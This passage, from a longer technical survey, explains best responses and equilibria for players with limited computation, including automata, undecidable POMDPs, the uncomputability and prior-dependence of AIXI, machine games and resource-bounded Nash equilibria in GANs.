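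Nachbar and Zame noted that automata may be unable to find their own best responses. The method must work for opponents of any size, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot store an arbitrarily large map.

All these methods assume that the player has the opponent's program. Without it, finding a best response can be very hard even against a simple automaton. Fortnow and Whang describe one with n states that works like a combination lock. It defects until the player enters a particular sequence of n − 1 moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. A player with the program can read the combination from it, but one who only observes the moves sees constant defection until the lock opens. For every deterministic way of trying combinations, some lock stays closed for at least 2^(n−1) rounds, which is over a billion for a lock with 31 states.

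Mor and colleagues show that restricting the opponent to simple automata can avoid this. For each pair of average payoffs, they allow only the simplest automaton that gives the player no reason to deviate from a cycle with those payoffs. There are fewer than 24Q³ such automata with Q states, so a player can learn in polynomial time which one it faces.

### Hidden states

If an automaton flips coins, the player may be unable to tell which state it is in, even if the player knows its full design. The player can then only work out a probability for each state from the history. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the map of situations may be infinite even if the automaton has few states. Planning researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

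Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, prove that no procedure can decide, for every such problem with an infinite horizon, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. They start from a question already known to be undecidable, which is whether some sequence of inputs makes an automaton with random transitions end in a favourable state with probability above c. One can try longer and longer sequences, but there is no computable bound on how long a sequence one must try before concluding that none works. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, applies the result to a broad class of problems in which the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

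The same question can arise in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under limit of means. Suppose the opponent defects while it reads the player's moves in short blocks, each of which encodes either an input to the automaton or "stop". After "stop", the opponent cooperates for ever if the automaton is in a favourable state and defects for ever otherwise. The player does best to defect from then on, earning 4 per round if the opponent cooperates and 1 if it defects. The player can therefore average more than 1 + 3c if and only if some sequence of inputs succeeds with probability above c. No procedure can decide this for every automaton, so no procedure can determine, for every coin-flipping automaton, how much a player can earn against it.

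Madani and colleagues also prove undecidability for discounted rewards. This is consistent with the effective-horizon argument, which gives the best attainable payoff to within any ε, because they ask whether that payoff exceeds an exact threshold. If the payoff equals the threshold, no approximation can settle the question. They extend their results to approximation problems, but the effective horizon still makes approximation possible when rewards are discounted and bounded.

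With a fixed number of rounds, the threshold question for a POMDP is decidable but PSPACE-complete. If the player can always see the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which a program can solve in polynomial time. Knowing the opponent's program is therefore less useful if the player cannot also infer the opponent's current state.

### How the answers depend on the assumptions

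In the table below, payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers unless stated otherwise, and "find" means that one procedure works for every opponent in the row. The rows on ε-best responses apply to any fixed ε above zero, except where an opponent may never answer or the payoff is the limit of means. In those rows, "failure" means that for at least one fixed ε, no procedure finds an ε-best response against every opponent.

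| Assumptions | Does one always exist? | Can a program always play one? | Can a procedure find one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds, opponent always answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by exhaustive search |
| One round, payoffs known only by approximation | Yes | Yes | No, but it can find an ε-best response |
| Discounting, opponent always answers, exact best response | Yes | No | No |
| Discounting, opponent always answers, ε-best response | Yes | Yes | Yes, by searching to the effective horizon |
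| Discounting, opponent may never answer, ε-best response | Yes | No, if it must be ε-best after every history | No |
| Limit of means, opponent always answers, exact best response | No | No | No |
| Limit of means, opponent always answers, ε-best response | Yes | No | No |
| Known deterministic automaton, either payoff | Yes | Yes | Yes, in polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Known coin-flipping automaton, limit of means, exact best response | No | No | No; even the attainable payoff is undecidable |

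## AIXI: the best response to an unknown environment

A player that does not have the opponent's program can still play a best response to its beliefs about the opponent. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI does this, giving positive probability to every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) proposes AIXI as a mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence. He argues that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those two problems are hard even to define well. AIXI treats all three as maximising reward in an unknown environment.

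### The belief

In each round, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. There are finitely many actions and percepts, and the agent discounts later rewards. An environment assigns a probability to every finite sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions, and percepts cannot depend on later actions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) includes all lower semicomputable environments.

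AIXI's belief includes all lower semicomputable environments, not just the computable ones, because a belief over a class of environments requires a list of them. A program can list all the lower semicomputable environments, but no program can list exactly the programs that always produce a next percept. If an environment's program might run forever without producing the next percept, the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter informally interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends.

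The belief gives each environment ν a weight w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints ν's number on the list. An environment that takes 20 bits to specify therefore has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 30. These lengths depend on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of a universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run every program. The weighted sum of all the environments is the universal mixture ξ:

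ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions), summed over all environments ν.

After each percept, Bayes' rule raises the weights of the environments that gave it a high probability and lowers the others.

### The choice of actions

If the agent knew the true probabilities, it could calculate the best attainable payoff from the Bellman equation, which the previous section used for finite automata. Hutter's main idea is to put ξ in place of the unknown probabilities and the complete history in place of the opponent's state. With a constant discount factor δ, the best attainable payoff after history h is

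V(h) = max over actions a of Σ over percepts e of ξ(e | h, a) × [(1 − δ)r + δV(hae)],

where r is the reward in e, and hae is the history h followed by a and e. Written out over several rounds, the formula takes a maximum over the first action, an average over the first percept, a maximum over the second action, and so on. The maximum over the second action comes after the average over the first percept because the agent can use what it has just learned. With two actions and four possible percepts, each further round multiplies the number of histories by eight, so looking ten rounds ahead involves about a billion.

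Looking ahead also gives the agent a reason to explore. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two inputs to an unknown function whose values are 1, 2, 3 or 4, and tries to keep the values low. All 16 such functions are equally likely. If the first input turns out to have the value 2, an agent that considers only the next round never tries the second, whose average value is 2.5. Trying it raises that round's value by 0.5 on average, but with probability 1/4 it reveals a value of 1, which lowers the value by 1 in every later round. An agent that minimises the total should therefore try the second input if at least three more rounds follow.

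AIXI is any policy that attains V(h) after every history, which makes it a global best response to ξ. A policy's payoff in ξ is a weighted average of its payoffs in the individual environments, so another policy may do better than AIXI in a given environment.

### Two obstacles

Both the belief and the maximisation create problems for a program. The simplest case of the belief is Solomonoff's prior, the counterpart of ξ for a predictor that takes no actions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that there are infinitely many such priors, depending on the universal machine, and that none is computable. Suppose a program could compute one of them. A second program could then write a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a next symbol that the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The prior's probability for the first t symbols would be at most 2^(−t). But the second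 program is one of the hypotheses in the prior. If its weight is, say, 2^(−20), the prior must give the first t symbols at least that probability for every t, which is impossible from the 21st symbol on. The same argument applies to ξ.

The maximisation is a problem even when the environment is known and computable, because a program cannot always recognise a tie between two actions. If a program could obtain the probabilities in ξ to any requested precision, it could compute an ε-best response, but it would still have this difficulty with exact best responses. Settling for an ε-best response does not make ξ itself computable.

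### Why no program plays AIXI

The best response to an uncomputable belief can still be computable. For example, if one action were best in every environment, a program could always take it. Leike and Hutter therefore had to prove separately that AIXI is uncomputable, and their proof holds for every universal machine and every way of breaking ties.

Suppose a program plays AIXI's policy. Then an environment μ can run this program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 each round while the agent does what the program would do, and 1 each round from the agent's first deviation onwards. Since μ is computable, it is on the list and has a positive weight w(μ).

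If AIXI acts in μ, it never deviates from its own policy, so it always receives 0. Hutter proved that if the true environment is on the list, the payoff that ξ predicts for AIXI's policy converges to the true payoff with probability 1. (An environment that contains another AIXI may not be on the list, because AIXI is uncomputable.) In μ, the true payoff is 0, so V(h) must eventually fall below w(μ).

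But μ has predicted every percept with certainty, so its weight has not fallen. A deviation now would earn 1 in every round if μ is the true environment, and at least 0 otherwise. The expected payoff from deviating is therefore at least w(μ). As V(h) is the best attainable payoff,

w(μ) > V(h) ≥ payoff from deviating ≥ w(μ),

which is a contradiction.

This proof does not rule out a computable ε-best response, because such a policy may pass up any gain smaller than ε, and w(μ) may be far smaller than ε.

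### Ties between actions

Leike and Hutter measure how uncomputable AIXI is using Δ₃ and Δ₄, two levels of the arithmetical hierarchy above Δ₂, the limit computable level. At Δ₃, a program's guesses settle on the right action if it can consult a device that solves the halting problem. Δ₄ requires a more powerful device.

The value V(h) is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to it. If two actions have exactly equal values, the order of their estimates may keep changing forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate might never settle on one. In a known computable environment, the program can bound its errors, so once it confirms that one action is better, that result is final. With ξ, it has no such bound, and the order of the estimates may always change later. Exact AIXI is therefore one level higher in the arithmetical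 hierarchy, at Δ₃.

An ε-best response avoids this problem. The program can keep its current choice until another action leads by more than a fixed margin. Because the guesses converge, it switches only finitely often and settles on an action within that margin of the best. As with known environments, the margins must shrink from round to round so that the total loss is at most ε. An ε-best version of AIXI is therefore limit computable.

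Leike and Hutter also construct a lower semicomputable environment in which ties encode whether a program halts on every input. The environment first shows the agent the number of a program. Action β then gives a reward of 1 in every round. Action α does the same if the program halts on a hidden input, which is input i with probability 2^(−i−1), and otherwise gives nothing. The two actions are equally good exactly when the program halts on every input, so a best-responding agent that chooses α in a tie answers a Π₂ question. If the program fails to halt only on input 30, α is worse by less than a billionth, so it can still be an ε-best response. The result depends on the rule for ties, because always choosing β is also a best response, and a program can easily do that.

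### Environments that end

The level also depends on how the agent counts rewards in an environment that may stop. In the equation for V(h), each reward counts once it arrives, even if the environment later stops. Leike and Hutter call this the recursive value. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon, which they call the iterative value, calculates the expected total reward over m rounds and then lets m grow. For each m, it includes only percept sequences that last at least m rounds. If an environment ends after round 50, none of its rewards count once m exceeds 50, so the agent in effect assumes that it will survive forever.

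An agent that uses the iterative value can make poor choices. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The agent chooses β, although α gives a hundred times the reward. Leike and Hutter therefore call the recursive value arguably the correct one.

The recursive value is also easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only increase the total, and a program can approach it from below. Dividing by the probability of the history so far, which a program can also approach from below, gives a limit computable value. With the iterative value, looking further ahead can also reduce the total, because some environments turn out to end. A reward counts only if, for every later round, the search for another percept succeeds. Checking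 this is a Π₂ question, which raises both AIXI and its ε-best version by one level. The problem disappears if the agent has a fixed, finite lifetime, as Leike and Hutter showed in their 2015 paper on AIXI.

The table gives the bounds from the 2017 paper. A policy is Σ₁-hard if a program with access to it could answer every Σ₁ question, including the halting problem, and Π₂-hard if such a program could answer every Π₂ question.

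| Agent | Exact best response | ε-best response |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
| Knows a lower semicomputable environment, recursive value | Δ₃; Π₂-hard in some environments | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard in some environments |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃; Σ₁-hard for some universal machines | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard for some universal machines |
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ₄; Π₂-hard for some universal machines | Δ₃; Π₂-hard for some universal machines |

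### Is AIXI limit computable?

The abstract of the 2017 paper states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the paper proves this only for the iterative value and for particular universal machines. In that case, even an ε-best response is Π₂-hard, so it cannot be limit computable. For the recursive value, Leike and Hutter show that exact AIXI is in Δ₃, is not computable for any universal machine, and is Σ₁-hard for some. A limit computable policy could meet all three conditions, so their results leave open whether recursive AIXI is limit computable.

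The lower bounds for ε-best responses need particular universal machines because they rely on giving one environment a large weight. With the recursive value, Leike and Hutter give a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves exactly like ξ until a certain observation reveals a number n. From then on, action α gives a reward of 1/2 in every round. Action β gives 1 in every round if a search involving n succeeds, and otherwise the environment ends. They mix this environment with ξ at a weight of 1/8, which keeps the weight of every other environment above zero. The right action is then better by at least 1/8, so a policy that is always within 1/9 of the best must solve the halting problem. With an ordinary machine, this environment might have a weight of 2^(−50), and an ε-best response could ignore it. Leike and Hutter note that their results would be stronger if these lower bounds held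 for every universal machine.

They consider their goal of a limit computable ideal agent achieved because an ε-best response to ξ has an anytime algorithm. They also let ε shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. But as in the toy game, an agent must act on its current guess, and even an hour of computing before each move does not guarantee a move within ε of the best.

### AIXItl

To make the agent computable, Hutter limits the length and running time of the policies. AIXItl considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. Each program proposes an action and estimates its payoff under ξ. A bad program could report a high estimate, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length in a formal logical system and admits only programs that it can prove never overestimate their payoff. In every round, it runs each admitted program for up to t steps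 and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

About 2^l programs fit within the limit of l bits, and each can run for up to t steps, so each round takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With a limit of 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, and a billion steps per program, that is about 10^39 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would take about 40 trillion years to choose one action, and each extra bit would double that time. The time needed for the initial search for proofs also grows exponentially with the maximum proof length.

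Hutter describes AIXItl as "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits t and l. He compares provable estimates, not actual payoffs. After every history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any admitted program. The comparison excludes programs that play very well but have no short proof of their estimates. AIXItl also uses about 2^l times as much computing time as each program it considers, so the result does not show that it plays a best response among programs with its own resources.

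### Would it help to compute AIXI?

Even an agent that computed AIXI exactly might behave very badly. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that its behaviour depends heavily on the universal machine that determines the weights. For any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, they construct a belief that makes AIXI follow π.

The construction uses an environment ν that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. The new belief gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It still gives every environment on the list a positive weight, so it is as universal as the original. While the agent follows π, both parts of the belief predict the same percepts, so their relative weights stay the same. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). A deviation earns nothing in ν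 and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected payoff is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following π has an expected payoff above ε under ξ, the only best response is to follow it.

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. For example, suppose that an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and that π is right only about every third bit. With ε = 0.01, a payoff of about 1/3 is easily enough to keep AIXI following π, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. The agent never finds out that the threatened punishment is imaginary, because it would have to deviate to do so. (If it cared only about the next reward, the threat would have no effect, and AIXI would learn to predict the sequence.)

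For any policy, there is a belief under which an agent with a finite lifetime has that policy as its only best response for as long as it follows it. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which every policy is a best response. For an agent that lives for m rounds, the prior's universal machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's m actions. Averaged over all possible scramblings, the actions don't affect the agent's rewards.

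Prediction with Solomonoff's prior is much less sensitive than AIXI to the choice of universal machine. When the sequence is computable, a different machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can correct a bad initial belief, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it takes.

Hutter called AIXI a theory without adjustable parameters and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He supported this partly by showing that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, so it does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. Suppose a rival policy seems to improve on a policy π. The two must choose different actions after some history.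 Another environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival does worse there. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program has to store only one history and one action.

Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its expected payoff under ξ, and AIXI also has the highest possible score on this measure. But if the measure and the agent use different universal machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

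Leike and Hutter accept the objection that the machines behind these beliefs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One suggestion is to require that the machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short extra program. This requirement leaves open the choice of the standard machine, and it still allows dogmatic beliefs about simple policies. For ε = 0.001, ten extra bits are enough to run the original machine on the dogmatic one, and running the dogmatic machine on the original one mainly requires adding a description of π.

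Leike and Hutter also suggest that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff used the same phrase in 1997 to defend his uncomputable prior. An uncomputable ideal can be useful if practical methods improve as they get closer to it. But with a dogmatic belief, a closer approximation to AIXI would only follow π more consistently.

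A more constructive reply is to make the agent explore. Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores whenever it expects to learn enough about its environment, and otherwise follows AIXI's policy. With a constant discount factor, the average gap between its expected payoff and the best attainable one shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. The 2017 paper gives a limit computable version. But the best attainable payoff here depends on the history so far, so an agent that walks into a trap where every policy earns nothing has no gap from then on and meets this criterion perfectly. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. For these reasons, Leike and Hutter doubt that the criterion is a good one, and they leave open what a good one would be.

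## Equilibrium among players with limited computation

Nash equilibrium compares each player's policy with every other policy. If players cannot search them all, we can keep the comparison but restrict it to the policies that each player could actually use. Let Sᵢ be the set of policies available to player i, and let Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) be its payoff when it plays πᵢ and the others play π₋ᵢ. Policies πᵢ from these sets form an ε-equilibrium relative to the sets if, for every player i and every alternative π′ᵢ in Sᵢ,

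Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − ε.

If each Sᵢ contains all policies and ε is 0, this is Nash equilibrium. Shrinking the sets only removes alternatives, so an equilibrium remains an equilibrium as long as the sets still contain the policies the players use in it. Enlarging the sets can destroy an equilibrium by adding alternatives.

Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, give an example based on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Both players receive the function's output for a random string of n bits, and try to name an input that gives this output. If only one succeeds, it wins 1 from the other. Players who can run any program can try all 2^n strings, and in equilibrium both of them succeed. But if their computing time must be polynomial in n, both players can name a random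 string in equilibrium, because no program they could switch to has more than a negligible chance of success. (The definition ignores negligible gains, since a player could otherwise always improve slightly by making a few more guesses.)

### Automata that cannot count to the last round

If the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a known last round, rational players defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Defecting in the second-last round then can't change what happens in the last, so both players defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

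A limit on memory can break this chain. Suppose there are ten rounds and both players play grim trigger, which earns each of them 30 in total. The only profitable deviation is to defect for the first time in round 10, which earns 31. An automaton needs ten states to do this. It observes the same move in every round while both players cooperate, so if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperation and never defect. An automaton with nine states therefore has to start defecting by round 9 or not at all, and the most it can earn by defecting is 29. Two grim triggers are an equilibrium if the limit is from two to nine states, but not if it is ten.

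Neyman introduced this explanation of cooperation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His players maximise their payoffs and have complete information about the game. He adds only a limit, which may be very large, on the complexity of their policies.

The automata may even have enough states to count all the rounds. Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), considers two-player games in which the number of rounds and both limits on states are at least n. If one of the limits grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the equilibrium payoffs approach the full range of feasible, individually rational payoffs, which give each player at least what it can secure for itself. Grim trigger is no longer enough to sustain cooperation here, because a player can count to the last round. Halpern and Pass (2014),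 in *Algorithmic Rationality*, note that the cooperative equilibria in this literature use complex policies and large automata, and they doubt that such equilibria explain why people cooperate.

The payoffs an equilibrium can support also depend on how severely the players can punish each other. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* includes a result on repeated matching pennies between automata of different sizes. The smaller player can flip a coin n times in advance and use an automaton with n states that repeats the resulting sequence forever. The larger automaton gains almost nothing from its extra states in the long run if its size grows more slowly than exponentially in n. With somewhat more than 2^n states, it can win almost every round. Winning that often against a player with 50 states takes about 10^15 states, so a moderate advantage in memory may help very little.

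*Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) matches an automaton against a perceptron, a simple neural network. Each can play policies that the other cannot, but cooperation in almost all rounds can still be an equilibrium outcome.

### When states cost something

A model may reduce a player's payoff for each state in the player's automaton instead of setting a fixed limit on states. According to Halpern and Pass, Rubinstein (1986) began this line of research by letting players choose automata and making their payoffs depend on both the moves and the number of states.

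Two grim triggers are then no longer an equilibrium, even if the game never ends and each state lowers a player's payoff only slightly. Neither automaton ever enters its defecting state, so a player does better to remove that state and always cooperate. But if one player always cooperates, the other does better to defect. In general, no equilibrium in such a model can include a state that play never reaches, because the player would do better without it. A player can therefore keep a threat only if the state that carries it out is also used in normal play.

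Cooperation is still possible if the players start by defecting. For example, an automaton can defect until the other player defects in the same round, then cooperate until the other player defects, and then start again. Two such automata defect once and cooperate from then on, so each earns a long-run average of 3. No policy earns a higher average against this automaton. A one-state automaton can earn at most 2.5 against it, by always defecting. If each state reduces a player's payoff by less than 0.5, the pair is an equilibrium under limit of means.

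### Players that run programs

Fortnow and Whang compare players with different kinds of computers. In repeated matching pennies, they describe a single program that eventually wins every round against any deterministic opponent that runs in polynomial time. The program works through a list of all such opponents. It plays the winning replies to the first one until it loses a round, then moves on to the next. It loses at most one round for each wrong opponent it tries and never moves past the right one. For opponents that are finite automata, they give a faster method that runs in polynomial time and needs a number of rounds polynomial in the number of the opponent's states.

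In the prisoner's dilemma, a wrong guess may bring permanent punishment, and Fortnow and Whang's opponent from the earlier section keeps every program well below the best payoff. Matching pennies has no such punishments, but it can still lack an equilibrium. Suppose both players must use deterministic programs that run in polynomial time. Each could switch to a program that simulates the other and wins every round, so in an equilibrium both would have to win every round, which is impossible.

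If there is no penalty for flipping coins, this problem disappears, because both players can choose heads or tails at random. Whether an equilibrium exists can thus depend on the penalty for randomising.

### Machine games

In Halpern and Pass's machine games, each player chooses a Turing machine, which receives the player's private information and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, such as the running time or the memory used. A player's payoff can depend on everyone's actions and on the complexity of everyone's machines.

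In one example, a player sees a large odd number and can guess whether it is prime. A correct guess earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to guess earns $1. Under standard game theory, the player should work out the answer, however large the number is. In a machine game, the player should decline if the computation costs more than the extra dollar.

Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors to show that a machine game may have no equilibrium. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Each player's utility is this payoff minus the complexity of their machine, which is 1 if the machine is deterministic and 2 if it randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed action gives at least as high an expected payoff as randomising, with lower complexity, so no player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players choose fixed actions, at least one of them is not winning and could do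 better by switching to the action that beats the other's.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when randomising is free but long computations are penalised. Suppose the penalty applies only after the first 10,000 steps. A machine that flips a coin at most T times can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^T, so it cannot produce exactly 1/3. The players can get extremely close by flipping two coins, assigning three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and trying again after the fourth. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is about 10^(−3010). The game therefore has an ε-equilibrium for a tiny ε, but no exact equilibrium. Halpern and Pass also prove that equilibria exist under certain natural conditions, such as free randomisation.

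Machine games offer a simpler explanation of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Halpern and Pass discount later rounds and penalize the use of memory. A player facing tit-for-tat gains by defecting in the last round, but must track the round number to do so. In their version of the game, the defection gains 2. With 100 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth less than 0.0001 at the start, so even a very small penalty for counting rounds makes it unprofitable. The explanation depends on which uses of memory are penalized. If remembering the other player's last move were also penalized, always cooperating would avoid that penalty and earn just as much against tit-for-tat, so the equilibrium would fail, as it does for grim trigger.

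Halpern and Pass assume that players already know from experience or theoretical analysis which machine is best. Their machine games therefore account for the complexity of playing a policy, but by default leave out the difficulty of finding one.

### An arms race without an equilibrium

If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because a player can always improve on a draw or a loss by naming a larger number. Halpern and colleagues build a version of this game in which the players compete in computing time.

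Both players receive the same set of puzzles and try to solve as many as possible, each by inverting a one-way function. Game n has about log n puzzles, and brute force solves puzzle i in roughly n^i steps. For example, when n = 1,024, the ten puzzles have hidden strings of 10, 20, and so on up to 100 bits. Trying every string takes about a thousand steps for the first puzzle, a million for the second and 10^30 for the last.

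Each player must choose a program whose running time is at most some fixed power of n. Suppose both programs take at most n^r steps. If the one-way function is hard enough to invert, they will very probably solve fewer puzzles than a limit that depends only on r. A player can then switch to a program whose running time has a larger exponent and solve more puzzles. The new program also runs in polynomial time, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The argument works for every pair of programs and every ε, so no ε-equilibrium exists either. It assumes that suitable one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

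A fixed limit of T steps does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Halpern and colleagues have two players play matching pennies and then use their remaining steps to print characters, with a bonus for the player who prints more. Flipping a coin takes at least one step, so a player that randomises could store a fixed best reply in its program and use the saved step to print another character. But if neither player randomises, the loser of matching pennies can switch to the winning action. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

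This game has no equilibrium even if the players choose from a finite set of machines. Nash's existence theorem for finite games relies on the fact that any random mixture of best responses is also a best response. Here mixing uses a computation step, so a mixture may be worse than the actions it combines.

### Resource-bounded Nash equilibrium

A player's search may be too limited to find policies that the player could easily play. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, base an equilibrium concept on what such a search can find. Their players are the two neural networks in a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator produces artificial data, and the classifier tries to tell it apart from real data. One network's gain is the other's loss. Each player may also choose at random among several networks.

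For each player i, let fᵢ(μⱼ) be the policy that its search returns against the opponent's mixture μⱼ. Oliehoek and colleagues call this a resource-bounded best response if it is the best of all the policies that the player can compute with its resources. The mixtures μᵢ and μⱼ form a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium if, for both players,

Uᵢ(μᵢ, μⱼ) ≥ Uᵢ(fᵢ(μⱼ), μⱼ).

Two players are in equilibrium if each searches once more and neither finds a policy that does better than their current mixture. If the searches always return ε-best responses, this is also an ε-Nash equilibrium, because each player's mixture does at least as well as the policy found, which is within ε of the best possible. The definition covers any search method, including gradient search that stops at a local optimum.

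To find such an equilibrium, Oliehoek and colleagues use an algorithm called Parallel Nash Memory. It starts with one network for each player. In every round, each player searches for a good response to the other's current mixture. If the two responses together bring a gain, the algorithm stores them and tests them against the opponent's stored networks. The new mixtures are an exact Nash equilibrium of the small game in which players can use only stored networks. The algorithm stops when the responses bring no total gain, which must eventually happen because it never discards a network and there are only finitely many to find.

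The proof that the algorithm stops at a resource-bounded equilibrium assumes that each search returns the best network it could have found. Gradient search does not guarantee this. If the generator's new response loses 0.3 and the classifier's gains 0.2, the total is -0.1, so the algorithm stops even though the classifier could still improve. Checking each player's gain separately would prevent this.

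The experiments date from 2018 and used small networks and artificial data drawn from 9 or 16 clusters. Parallel Nash Memory produced data from every cluster, whereas ordinary GANs missed some. In one task, Parallel Nash Memory used 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN. Its classifier gave outputs of about 0.5 near the real data, as theory predicts for a Nash equilibrium. Oliehoek and colleagues also trained new networks to exploit the finished solutions. These networks gained less against Parallel Nash Memory than against ordinary GANs or MGAN, a variant with several generators. Making the GANs and MGANs larger did not reliably make them harder to exploit.

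The comparison with MGAN was closer on data quality. In the conference version, Oliehoek and colleagues note that MGAN missed one cluster in one task but may have covered individual clusters more fully. The searches also started from random weights, so the algorithm ran for a fixed number of rounds instead of stopping the first time it failed to improve. The results therefore support the method for training these small networks, but they do not confirm that it reached a resource-bounded equilibrium.

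### Testing promises instead of comparing policies

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop the best response. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions and estimates its reward before each choice. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward for choosing it.

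The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent gets this evidence by following the hypothesis's recommendations in some rounds, as tests. The hypothesis's record is the sum of the actual rewards minus the predicted rewards in these tests. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

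Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Following it always yields the promised reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must then also be at least 0.6. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, it has to learn to take the sure option almost always.

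The criterion uses only the rewards that the agent receives, not those it would have received from other options. This matters when the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent can never choose the better option, because choosing either one makes the other better. An agent that meets the criterion learns to choose the first option.

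Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to the limit of their wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that overpromises therefore loses wealth, but it receives small allowances so that it can always bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, so, like AIXI, it lies outside the class it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, except in some trivial cases, no agent can meet the criterion within the same time limit as the hypotheses.

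When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can learn to play almost any combination of actions that gives each more than its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a fixed action. Each agent considers only the reward in the current round, so the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choice. The agents can still learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, for example if both test defection in the same rare rounds. Each then earns only 1 when it defects, which gives it grounds to reject a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 4.

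The guarantee can be very weak. In matching pennies, the maximin payoff is −1, because either action can lose. The theorem therefore allows two agents to settle on a pattern in which one wins about 99% of the rounds. At a Nash equilibrium, both would average 0. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of the agents' actions converge to Nash equilibria.

### Is this too permissive?

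If an equilibrium depends on which improvements players find, poor search makes it easier to reach. If every player's search always returns that player's current policy, no player finds an improvement, so every set of policies is an equilibrium. Machine games are similarly flexible. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any computable set of policies becomes an equilibrium if every alternative carries a large enough penalty.

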